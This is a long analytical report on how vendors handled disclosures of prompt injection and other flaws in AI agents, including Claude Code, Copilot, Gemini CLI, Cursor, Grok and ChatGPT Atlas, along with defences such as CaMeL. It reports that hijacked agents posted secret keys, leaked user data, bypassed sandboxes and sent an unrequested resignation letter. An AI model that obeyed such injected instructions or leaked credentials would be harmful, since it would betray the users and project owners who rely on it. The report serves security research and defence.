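Microsoft's customers could not inspect the repairs to Microsoft 365 Copilot, but they eventually got a CVE number and a public account of each flaw. Users of some AI coding assistants have received less. These tools read a project's files, change its code and run commands, so an attacker who hijacks one can do a lot of damage. Coordinated disclosure has failed when some vendors paid for a report and changed something without issuing a public warning, and when others left a flaw unfixed for so long that the finder published it anyway.

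### Secret keys in three companies' tools

On GitHub, anyone can usually propose a change to a public project (a pull request) or report a bug (an issue). GitHub Actions can run programs automatically when this happens. Some projects use it to run an AI agent that reviews the change or deals with the issue. The agent reads text written by strangers, and it often also has access to the owner's secret keys, for example to use a paid model or edit the project.

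In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that strangers could exploit Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed code changes for security problems. Instructions in the title of a pull request could make the agent run commands. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal keys, and Guan showed that it could. The agent posted the keys in its own review.

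Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then found the same weakness in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Copilot had three extra protections against key theft, and Guan got past all of them. The table draws on Guan's own account, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

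| Company | Bounty | Reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | A known "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

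Anthropic paid Guan in November 2025 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then reverse-engineered GitHub's software and showed that GitHub had designed it to keep these keys away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. Guan published his findings on 15 April. None of the three companies had issued a CVE number or an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions.

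Anthropic's $100 payment seems low for a flaw with a severity score of 9.4. Anthropic's later bounty rules allow the same amount for a report that only leads the company to document a risk, so it may have seen the warning in the documentation as the main remedy.

The changes were narrow. Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan writes that another common command would expose the same keys, though he told SecurityWeek that he had not tried a complete attack after the change. Google left its agent's tools unchanged. Guan wanted vendors to list the few tools an agent needs and refuse everything else, which would also stop commands that nobody had thought to block.

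Microsoft found a related leak soon afterwards in a different Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had kept the secret keys from the tool that runs commands, but not from the tool that reads files. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May. Because the products differ, this doesn't show that the earlier fix failed. In both cases, though, Anthropic closed one route to the keys while leaving them within the agent's reach. Microsoft had started looking after it noticed people attempting prompt injection against AI agents in public projects.

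### Who stays exposed on an old version

Project owners choose which version of a GitHub Action to run, and many "pin" one version so that the tool cannot change unexpectedly. This is normally a sensible precaution. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version. They would get Anthropic's change only by updating, and nobody had told them to. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that without a CVE number, scanners will not flag the old version.

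The projects most at risk run an agent on strangers' submissions and give it access keys. By default, GitHub withholds keys when someone proposes a change from their own copy of a project, but some owners override this. A stolen key for a paid model might only cost the owner money, but one that can edit the project could let an attacker alter its code and endanger people who install the software.

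Updating does not cancel a key that someone has already stolen. The owner has to replace it, but has no particular reason to do so without a warning. The theft may also be hard to notice, because the attacker can restore a harmless title and delete the agent's message.

An advisory here would have needed different advice from curl's, since the new version blocked only one command. The most useful advice would have been to change the settings so that the agent runs on an outsider's work only after a project member approves it. Anthropic's documentation recommends this, but an owner who set up the tool before November 2025 had little reason to read it again.

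EchoLeak had received a CVE number in 2025, as had prompt injection flaws in both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. That makes the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents, which The Next Web partly blames for the silence, a weak excuse. Anthropic could distinguish its review tool from Claude Code, which was supposed to ask before running commands that could send data out but failed to. Anthropic says it never designed the review tool to resist prompt injection. GitHub can't make that argument as easily, because it had built protections for exactly these keys.

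Guan also complained about Claude Code's network sandbox, which should let the agent connect only to approved addresses. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two ways around it. Another researcher found that a setting meant to block every connection allowed them all. That flaw received a CVE number, but the number was assigned to a software library inside Claude Code that most users would not know by name. Guan found that a specially formed address could pass as an approved one. This second flaw received no CVE number, and Anthropic did not mention it in the release notes.

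Anthropic replied that its own team had already fixed the flaw in a version released on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan reported it. That is a good reason to treat his report as a duplicate, but it doesn't help users who had relied on the sandbox since October. Both flaws were mistakes in ordinary code, so the usual difficulties of assigning vulnerability numbers to a model's behaviour did not arise.

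### Rehberger's reports of August 2025

Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, published reports of flaws in AI agents, mostly coding assistants, almost every day in August 2025. According to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and told each vendor before publishing. Many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, but others ignored his reports for months or stopped replying. The series' website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), gives accountability as a reason for exposing unresponsive vendors.

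Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, the last of which demonstrates a self-spreading attack, but does not tally the fixes. Rehberger's posts and his December talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), allow a partial count. Vendors had fixed or mitigated at least nine of the reported flaws by the end of 2025, and at least seven others had no known fix when he published them.

| Product | Reports counted | Outcome |
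|---|---|---|
| Amp | 3 | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | 3 | Fixed or mitigated |
| Claude Code | 1 | Fixed on 6 June 2025, 11 days after the report |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 | Fixed on 12 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | Fixed by December 2025 |
| Devin | 3 | Questions about fixes unanswered after 120 days |
| Windsurf | 3 | Questions about fixes unanswered after about three months |
| Google Jules | 1 | Cause not addressed in Google's models by December 2025 |

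Vendors did not always announce fixes promptly. Amazon fixed one of its flaws on 17 July, 12 days after Rehberger reported it, but did not issue an advisory until 7 October, and the advisory had no CVE number. Rehberger had already described the flaw on his blog in August.

The Google flaw involves characters that are invisible on screen but that Gemini models interpret as instructions. Rehberger first reported it in February 2024. According to Embrace the Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Amp and Amazon protected their own products at the application level, so a company can sometimes fix a flaw that comes from the underlying model. Every other company building on such a model has to know that it needs to do the same.

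In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) thought that vendors had mostly left flaws unfixed where a fix would make the tool much less useful. This seems a good explanation for Devin, an agent that carries out programming jobs on its own computer in the cloud. Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* recounts that Rehberger had advised its maker, Cognition, to restrict internet access by default. Customers might well reject a restriction that made Devin less useful. But this doesn't explain why Cognition acknowledged his reports in April 2025 and then left his questions unanswered, since a vendor that decides to accept a risk can still tell the researcher and its customers.

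Windsurf behaved similarly after Rehberger's reports of 30 May. He left the attack text out of Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* because the flaws were still open. The company then contacted him and promised fixes but gave no date. Publicity doesn't seem to have improved its handling of other reports. On 1 August, HiddenLayer (2025) told Windsurf about another leak of secrets. It had received no response by mid-September and published on 17 October.

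### Cursor's bug and the seven-month wait

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI products, waited longer. On 15 December 2025 it told Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that opening a project on Windows could run an attacker's program. The editor needs Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and it looked for Git in places that included the project's folder. Whoever supplied the project could put a malicious program in that folder under Git's name. The developer saw no warning. This was a conventional software bug that didn't involve prompt injection or any other manipulation of a model.

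Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a long series of failed attempts to report a bug to Cursor. Mindgard wrote to Cursor's security address, followed up, and then publicly asked for a contact. Cursor's security chief explained that an automated step had failed and invited Mindgard to resubmit the report through HackerOne, where the bounty programme closed it as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the bug and passed the details to Cursor, which again stopped responding. Mindgard published on 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first message, and included temporary ways to block the attack.

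Cursor's public position then changed more than once. It's FOSS reports that a spokesperson first said the company was addressing the problem. But Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) called the report out of scope because, under a "shared responsibility model", customers decide which projects to open. Cursor admitted that it should have replied to Mindgard sooner. It also pointed customers to Workspace Trust, a setting that restricts what an unfamiliar project can do.

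Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* objects that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. It also lists several Git tools whose makers had fixed the same kind of bug. In August Cursor updated its statement to say the editor no longer runs a planted copy of Git when someone opens a folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Since this fix removed nothing users wanted, it is hard to see why they should have been left at risk until then.

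For some weeks this fix, too, was unannounced. Press reports quoted Cursor as saying it had addressed the issue on 13 July, a day before Mindgard published, but Cursor had not told customers which version contained the change. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer on Cursor's forum wrote that their security team had paused use of the editor and that most security reviews would not accept press coverage in place of a vendor statement. The customer's own tests suggested that the bug was gone, but Cursor still officially described it as a matter of trust settings. Cursor eventually confirmed that the code had changed and promised to work on how it communicates such issues.

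The bug did get a CVE number, on 17 July according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026). MITRE's record, *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), credits Mindgard with the discovery and cites an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, not from Cursor. So a researcher can sometimes get a flaw into the catalogue when the vendor has published nothing, but an outsider is less able to say which version contains the fix, which the customer needed to know.

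### A Grok leak reported in June and working in August

On 3 June 2026 the security company Adversa AI told xAI about a data leak in its chatbot, Grok. A user only had to ask Grok to summarise an attacker's web page. The page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok's filters could not read but which Grok decrypted by running code. Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, it did not answer messages on 4 and 10 August, and the attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa published its findings the next day but left out the attack text.

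Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also found that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication. Adversa had waited 78 days, 12 fewer than the customary 90. Waiting the full 90 might have mattered if xAI had been working towards a date, but it had given Adversa no sign of one.

xAI had dismissed similar warnings before. Rehberger reported several flaws in Grok in 2024, including leaks of users' data, and xAI closed them all as "Informational", as Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, relates. One of the leaks still worked after xAI closed the report, according to Embrace the Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. xAI claimed that it had no practical impact.

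Adversa used a related technique to get forbidden answers from Gemini, a live Google product, but did not report it to Google because the company's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the technique worked much less often. Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

### Bargury and Thacker on what to report

Some researchers think that private reporting is the wrong procedure for most prompt injections. Michael Bargury, who writes the blog mbgsec, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that vendors cannot fix prompt injection, and that users may wrongly believe they are safe when a vendor announces it has blocked one prompt. In his view, a successful injection demonstrates the tradeoff a vendor has made between an agent's power and its risk, and customers need such demonstrations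 to judge that tradeoff.

Bargury would treat injections like malware. Security teams share what they find about new viruses as quickly as possible, rather than reporting each one privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He would reserve vulnerability disclosure for an agent's architecture, meaning what it can read, which tools it has and what limits apply to them. Vendors can make mistakes in that architecture and correct them.

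The comparison with malware has a weak point. As Bargury acknowledges, security teams mostly share a file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file but cannot recreate it. A hash of a malicious sentence would be almost useless, since changing one character produces a different hash. Sharing the sentence itself would help defenders test their products, but it would also give attackers a working injection. Attackers already have the malware that circulates this way, whereas a researcher may be the only person who knows about a new injection. The damage might also spread to other products, since Rehberger found that injections often work unchanged on several agents.

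His argument about architecture is stronger. Guan's main finding is that the agent reads strangers' text, can run commands and can reach secret keys. Project owners could act on a warning about this without seeing the title that hijacked Claude. Rehberger took roughly this approach with Windsurf, as did Adversa with Grok.

Joseph Thacker's *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* also shifts attention away from the injected text, but is more optimistic about repair. Thacker estimates that in about 95 per cent of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets a hijacked model do. An assistant that reads email might leak the emails' contents by loading an image, sending a message or visiting a web page. Each is a separate bug that needs its own fix, even if the same injection triggers all three. Thacker complains that bounty programmes often reject the second and third as duplicates,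 which has cost him and other researchers money.

This describes most of the cases well. A stranger's page could get Grok to build an address and send private data to it, and xAI could restrict that whether or not it could stop the injection. Microsoft's separate repairs to Copilot followed the same logic. Google responded to Guan by adding rules for the model to follow and left its tools unchanged, which is the kind of fix Thacker considers incomplete. His approach would also make CVE numbers easier to assign, because "this version lets strangers obtain the owner's keys" describes a specific fault in one product that a later version can correct.

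The 95 per cent is Thacker's impression rather than a count, and he accepts that some cases don't fit. His example is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker who can write to the logs might get it to ignore a real break-in, and there is no permission the vendor could remove to prevent this, because the product is the model's judgement. David C's recruitment system has the same problem if a hidden line raises a candidate's score. Claude Code Security Review partly shares it. Without its dangerous tools it could no longer leak keys, but a stranger might still get it to approve harmful code.

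Neither argument is very relevant to the Cursor bug, which Cursor was able to fix. By Bargury's own test, the bug was suitable for private reporting. It still took longer to resolve than many of the prompt injections, so the novelty of AI can't explain every breakdown in disclosure.

### Whether users can choose what to trust

Cursor's argument about shared responsibility resembles GitHub's bounty rule on prompt injection and Anthropic's advice to use its review tool only on trusted pull requests. The argument has some merit, because no vendor can make an agent safe in every setup, and a project owner who lets strangers trigger an agent with powerful keys has made a choice the vendor cannot see or undo. In 2024 Anthropic closed Rehberger's report that a web page could make Claude install malware, saying its disclaimer already covered the risk.

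Users have a real choice only if they know they are making one. In Guan's attack on Copilot, the malicious instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so a project member who gave the issue to Copilot had read only the harmless part. Opening a folder in Cursor ran the code inside, even when the developer was opening it to decide whether to trust that code. Grok's users asked for a summary of a page, which most people would not think of as trusting it.

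Anthropic's advice gives owners more control, because they can require approval before the agent runs. It also makes the tool less useful. The agent can still catch honest mistakes in trusted colleagues' work, but maintainers who get changes from strangers probably want help reviewing those changes most.

### When private reporting works

The best argument for private reporting is that it often gets flaws fixed quickly. AimLabs told Cursor about a prompt injection flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor released a patch a day later, CyberScoop reports. AimLabs published its findings a month after the patch. Anthropic took 11 days to fix the flaw Rehberger reported in Claude Code and six to fix the one Microsoft reported. If the finders had published first, attackers could have used those days to do real harm.

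Long secrecy has its own risk, since other people may find the same flaw. At least two other researchers independently reported the GitHub Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2025, and attackers could have found it too. A deadline therefore protects users as well as putting pressure on the vendor, if the finder is willing to publish when it passes.

Publishing a flaw does not guarantee a fix. Windsurf promised fixes but gave no date, and Grok was still leaking when Adversa published its account. Cursor's change and Mindgard's article came at almost the same time, so it is uncertain which prompted the other, though the official confirmation came later.

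How much to publish depends on the flaw. Rehberger and Adversa could describe what an attacker might achieve without publishing the text that achieved it. Mindgard could not do the same, because anyone who knew where Cursor looked for Git also knew how to attack it. A vaguer warning would have helped attackers less, but developers would not have known which file to block.

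## ChatGPT's Atlas browser, continuous patching and limits on agents

Cursor and xAI left flaws open for months after outsiders reported them. OpenAI automatically attacks its Atlas browser agent and retrains the model on the attacks that succeed, to try to fix flaws before outsiders report them. Its attacks now succeed far less often, but OpenAI does not expect to eliminate prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks the problem may never be eliminated, and concludes that designers should limit what an agent can do when an attack succeeds. By early 2026 OpenAI was also imposing some limits of this kind.

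### Attacks in the first weeks

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. In its agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to email, shops or a bank. Within days, people were posting injections that worked on it. Fortune (2025) describes one in which buttons on a web page secretly changed the user's clipboard. Babu (2025), in *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, reports two more problems from the same month: attackers could tamper with the assistant's memory, and a website could show AI agents a different page from the one people see.

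Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, pointed to a system for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns. Atlas also limited the agent in two ways. Logged-out mode let it work without access to the user's accounts, and Watch Mode was meant to keep the user in control on sensitive sites.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX found a weakness in Atlas and other AI browsers, including Perplexity's Comet. A malicious page posed as a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers, and agents that accepted the game's logic became easier to steer into giving away passwords. LayerX told the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, according to *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026). OpenAI fixed the weakness in Atlas, while Perplexity closed the report without changing anything. Anthropic tried to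 fix its Claude extension for Chrome, but LayerX found that the patch had not solved the problem.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, describes a language model that acts as an attacker. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacker starts with a goal, such as making the agent send an email, and writes a possible injection. A simulator runs the agent against that injection and returns a record of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers have less information because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning.

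In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against these attacks, focusing on those that currently succeed. By the time of the post, all Atlas users had a model trained this way. OpenAI had also strengthened the safeguards around the model, and it can feed real attackers' techniques into the same process.

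After the update, the agent noticed the injection and warned the user, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The experiments on Go programs and language model defences showed that this kind of result is weak evidence about new attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI itself considered prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) called the risks "a feature not a bug".

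When a company finds its own flaws, no outsider sets a deadline or checks the fix. OpenAI published one example of an attack in December but did not say how many others it had found or how often they worked.

### Attack success rates in 2026

In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, OpenAI's strongest automated attacker, on a copy of Gray Swan's contest for indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI published the results. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human participants. This is good evidence that a company can find attacks most outsiders would miss. An early version of GPT-Red had also found a new type of direct attack, which worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

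Indirect attacks, which matter most for a browser, were harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05 per cent for its direct attacks. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a perfect score for an updated version of the model on an older test of known attacks hidden in material from connected apps. That score alone could wrongly suggest that the problem was solved. OpenAI has since dropped the test because recent models do too well on it.

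OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the next major model resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. But OpenAI both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red's attacks, so part of the gain may be specific to attacks of that kind. GPT-5.6 had done much worse against categories of attack held out of its training.

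An average over all attempts can also hide a serious weakness. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's figures for one type of agent. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent had still succeeded by then. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would almost never all have failed, so the agent must have been much more resistant in some situations than in others. Astra's 0.21 per cent could likewise come mostly from a few situations in which attacks usually work.

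None of these figures measures Atlas itself, which OpenAI had scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, before Astra came out. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to OpenAI cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic, and does not present it as a retreat from browsing. OpenAI moved the agent into its ChatGPT desktop app, which can also log in to users' accounts. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* warned that a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates, which would end the protection that continuous patching gives its users.

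### The case for making attacks expensive

The best argument for this policy comes from *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team. They start from the common view in security that no computer system is completely safe, so defenders try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They recommend repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, and hope that prompt injections will follow the same course as buffer overflows. These memory bugs were a major problem in the early 2000s, and defenders have since largely contained but not eliminated them.

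OpenAI's figures fit this argument. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 480 tries on average to succeed once against Astra, compared with about 27 against GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike most attackers, OpenAI can also inspect its models, knows its own defences and has enormous computing power. Customers give up little, since Wallace and colleagues found that their training left the model's normal abilities intact and did not make it refuse more legitimate requests.

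An attacker can send 480 emails for almost nothing, so the extra attempts matter mainly because they give the vendor more chances to notice an attack. David C recommends keeping detailed logs for this reason, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures may show up as failed tool calls. The potential gain also matters, because hundreds of attempts may be too much trouble for one stranger's shopping history but worthwhile for a chief executive's mailbox.

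OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder calls this comparison misleading. One important difference is that a scammer has to fool each person separately, whereas millions of users may rely on the same model, so an injection that works against one user may work against many. Sharing a model also helps the defender, because OpenAI can retrain it for everyone at once, which isn't possible with people.

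### Limiting what a confused model can do

David C thinks prompt injection is better understood as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can reach, and then decide whether the result would be tolerable.

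David C also fears that, as companies build generative AI into most of their applications, they will face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. The attacks became rare after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults.

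Microsoft's comparison with buffer overflows partly supports him. Patching individual bugs helped, but so did protections that work even against undiscovered bugs. He mentions one such protection, a feature of some processors that labels each piece of memory with its purpose and enforces the separation. Nobody has built an equivalent inside a language model, so for now the limits have to be outside it.

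David C still sees value in measures that make attacks harder, but he objects to depending on them when a fooled agent could do serious damage. OpenAI, by contrast, wants people to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". A 99.79 per cent success rate may justify that trust when the agent only summarises the news, but the rate is harder to accept when the agent can move money.

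### An assistant that reads strangers' email

In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to summarise unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an attacker. The theft requires the agent to be able to read strangers' mail, open private files and send messages, so removing any one of these abilities would stop it.

| Power removed | What this prevents | What could still go wrong | What the user loses |
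|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | Direct attacks by unknown senders | An attacker writes from a trusted contact's stolen account | Summaries of mail from new customers, shops or recruiters |
| Opening private files | Theft of the tax documents | The agent leaks other emails or sends a damaging message | Answers that draw on the user's own records |
| Sending messages | Theft by email, and messages in the user's name | The summary is false, or data leaves through a web address | Automatic replies and forwarding |

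Cutting off strangers' mail is the most thorough measure, but for many people it would defeat the purpose of the assistant. Blocking access to files gives only partial protection, because a mailbox is itself full of private information, and the fake resignation letter didn't require any. Preventing the agent from sending mail would be less restrictive, since it could still write drafts for the user to check. But the designer would also have to block every other way for data to leave, which Microsoft has found difficult with Copilot.

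Asking for approval before each message is a compromise between full access and none. Few people would approve a resignation letter they had not asked for, but they might miss one wrong address in an otherwise normal reply, especially after approving dozens of others that day. OpenAI says its agents are supposed to ask before sending an email, and advises users to check these requests carefully. It does not explain why this step did not stop the resignation letter.

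A designer can also remove some of an agent's powers temporarily. Under the rule of thumb that David C passes on, the agent would lose access to private files and the ability to send messages once it started working on a stranger's email. It could still summarise the inbox, but it could not answer a new accountant's request for last year's tax return unless the user stepped in.

Some limits on agents only cap the damage from a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest the system allowed. It also offered a new item worth more than $100 at that price and cancelled another customer's order. The price floor held even though the model had been fooled, but one based on each item's cost would have been far more useful.

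### OpenAI's move towards fixed limits

By March 2026 OpenAI's description of the problem was much closer to the National Cyber Security Centre's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filtering inputs is not enough, because the best attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. It gives the example of an email about staff restructuring that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The email read like ordinary office business and worked in 50 per cent of OpenAI's tests. That rate would just have met the threshold OpenAI set for its Safety Bug Bounty two weeks later.

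OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it trains the worker and also uses a computer system to limit refunds. An attacker needs both a "source", which is a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In the tax example, the source is the incoming email and the sink is the agent's ability to send email.

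One of OpenAI's safeguards, Safe Url, tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, for instance as part of a web address. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applied this safeguard to Atlas when the agent opened pages or saved bookmarks. Most people would notice little difference, but the protection works only if the detector recognises the information.

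Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's firmest protection against data theft. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as an optional setting for organisations with people at high risk of attack, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. It also turns off agent mode, the research tool, file downloads and images in ordinary answers.

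Even then, OpenAI acknowledges in *Lockdown Mode*, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect the coding assistant Codex, and data might still leak through connected apps. OpenAI says most people do not need Lockdown Mode. For everyone else, it labels some features that connect to the internet "Elevated Risk", and plans to remove each label once the feature is secure enough for general use.

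### What CaMeL protects and what it costs

CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tries to keep more of the agent's usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which David C cites as one of the first major publications on this approach. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a tax return to the accountant whose address is in Maria's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

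1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, get the tax return and send it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a set of rules. One might require the user's approval before a private file goes to an address taken from an email.

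A hidden instruction in Maria's email cannot add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. The instruction might still make the second model return the attacker's address, but the rule would then require the user's approval. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, but it depends on someone writing good rules and on the user reading the approval request.

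The design works poorly when the right steps depend on the email's contents. If the user writes "do whatever Maria asks", the first model cannot write a complete program in advance. CaMeL also can't guarantee an accurate summary, since a hidden instruction could distort the text the second model returns.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, a modest loss for much stronger protection. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a usefulness score of only 27.5 per cent for CaMeL, but it used different tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The loss probably depends on how often a user's request determines the steps in advance. A browser agent like the one in Atlas is a hard case because it often has to read a page before it can choose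 which button to press.

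## Shared reporting systems and legal duties

When OpenAI retrained one model, it protected everyone who used its Atlas browser but not people using other companies' agents. LayerX found that a fake puzzle game could mislead several AI browsers, and it had to deal with each maker separately, with mixed results. Different companies' products often share weaknesses, and many of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests also worked on other companies' models.

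Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the vulnerability reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. Researchers who find a flaw may not be free to tell those competitors either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties do not clearly allow participants to report a universal jailbreak to a second company. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers tell other affected vendors.

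### Invisible characters in language services

The problem is older than ChatGPT. In about 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that they could change how a computer stored text without changing how it looked on screen. The altered text caused errors in commercial services for translation, search and the detection of abusive language. Someone could use this technique to hide hate speech from a filter or produce a false translation.

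The researchers told contacts at the affected companies and proposed defences, such as cleaning up text before it reached a model. Boucher (2024) reports in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that the companies had changed virtually nothing more than two years later. The exception was Google, whose translation service now resisted invisible characters and lookalike letters but not characters that reverse the direction of text. *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, states that the researchers told four suppliers and that Microsoft was reportedly working on a fix.

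The same team then reported a related trick, Trojan Source, which made program code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer interpreted it differently. They told 19 suppliers of programming tools before publishing, and most took action. Boucher suggests several reasons for the contrast. Retraining a large model takes time and money, operating system developers expect to ship urgent patches while data scientists do not, and the press was much more interested in Trojan Source.

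The two disclosures also differed in other ways. For Trojan Source, the team had a publication date agreed with the vendors, two CVE numbers and help from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. For the language services, they had only informal contacts, because they assumed that bug bounties would not cover machine learning. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how they reported the flaws rather than who received the reports. But the weakness has persisted, as Rehberger's long-unresolved report about invisible characters in Gemini shows.

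Trojan Source also shows how much work it takes to notify a whole industry. Answering questions from the first 13 recipients was a full-time job for several weeks. CERT/CC accepted the case on the day the team asked for help, gave them access to VINCE, a shared message board where vendors could talk to each other, and added more vendors. Some makers of programming languages argued that code editors should deal with the problem, just as NVIDIA argues that applications rather than models should receive CVE numbers. The developers of the Julia programming language, who were not among the early recipients, added a defence after the team published.

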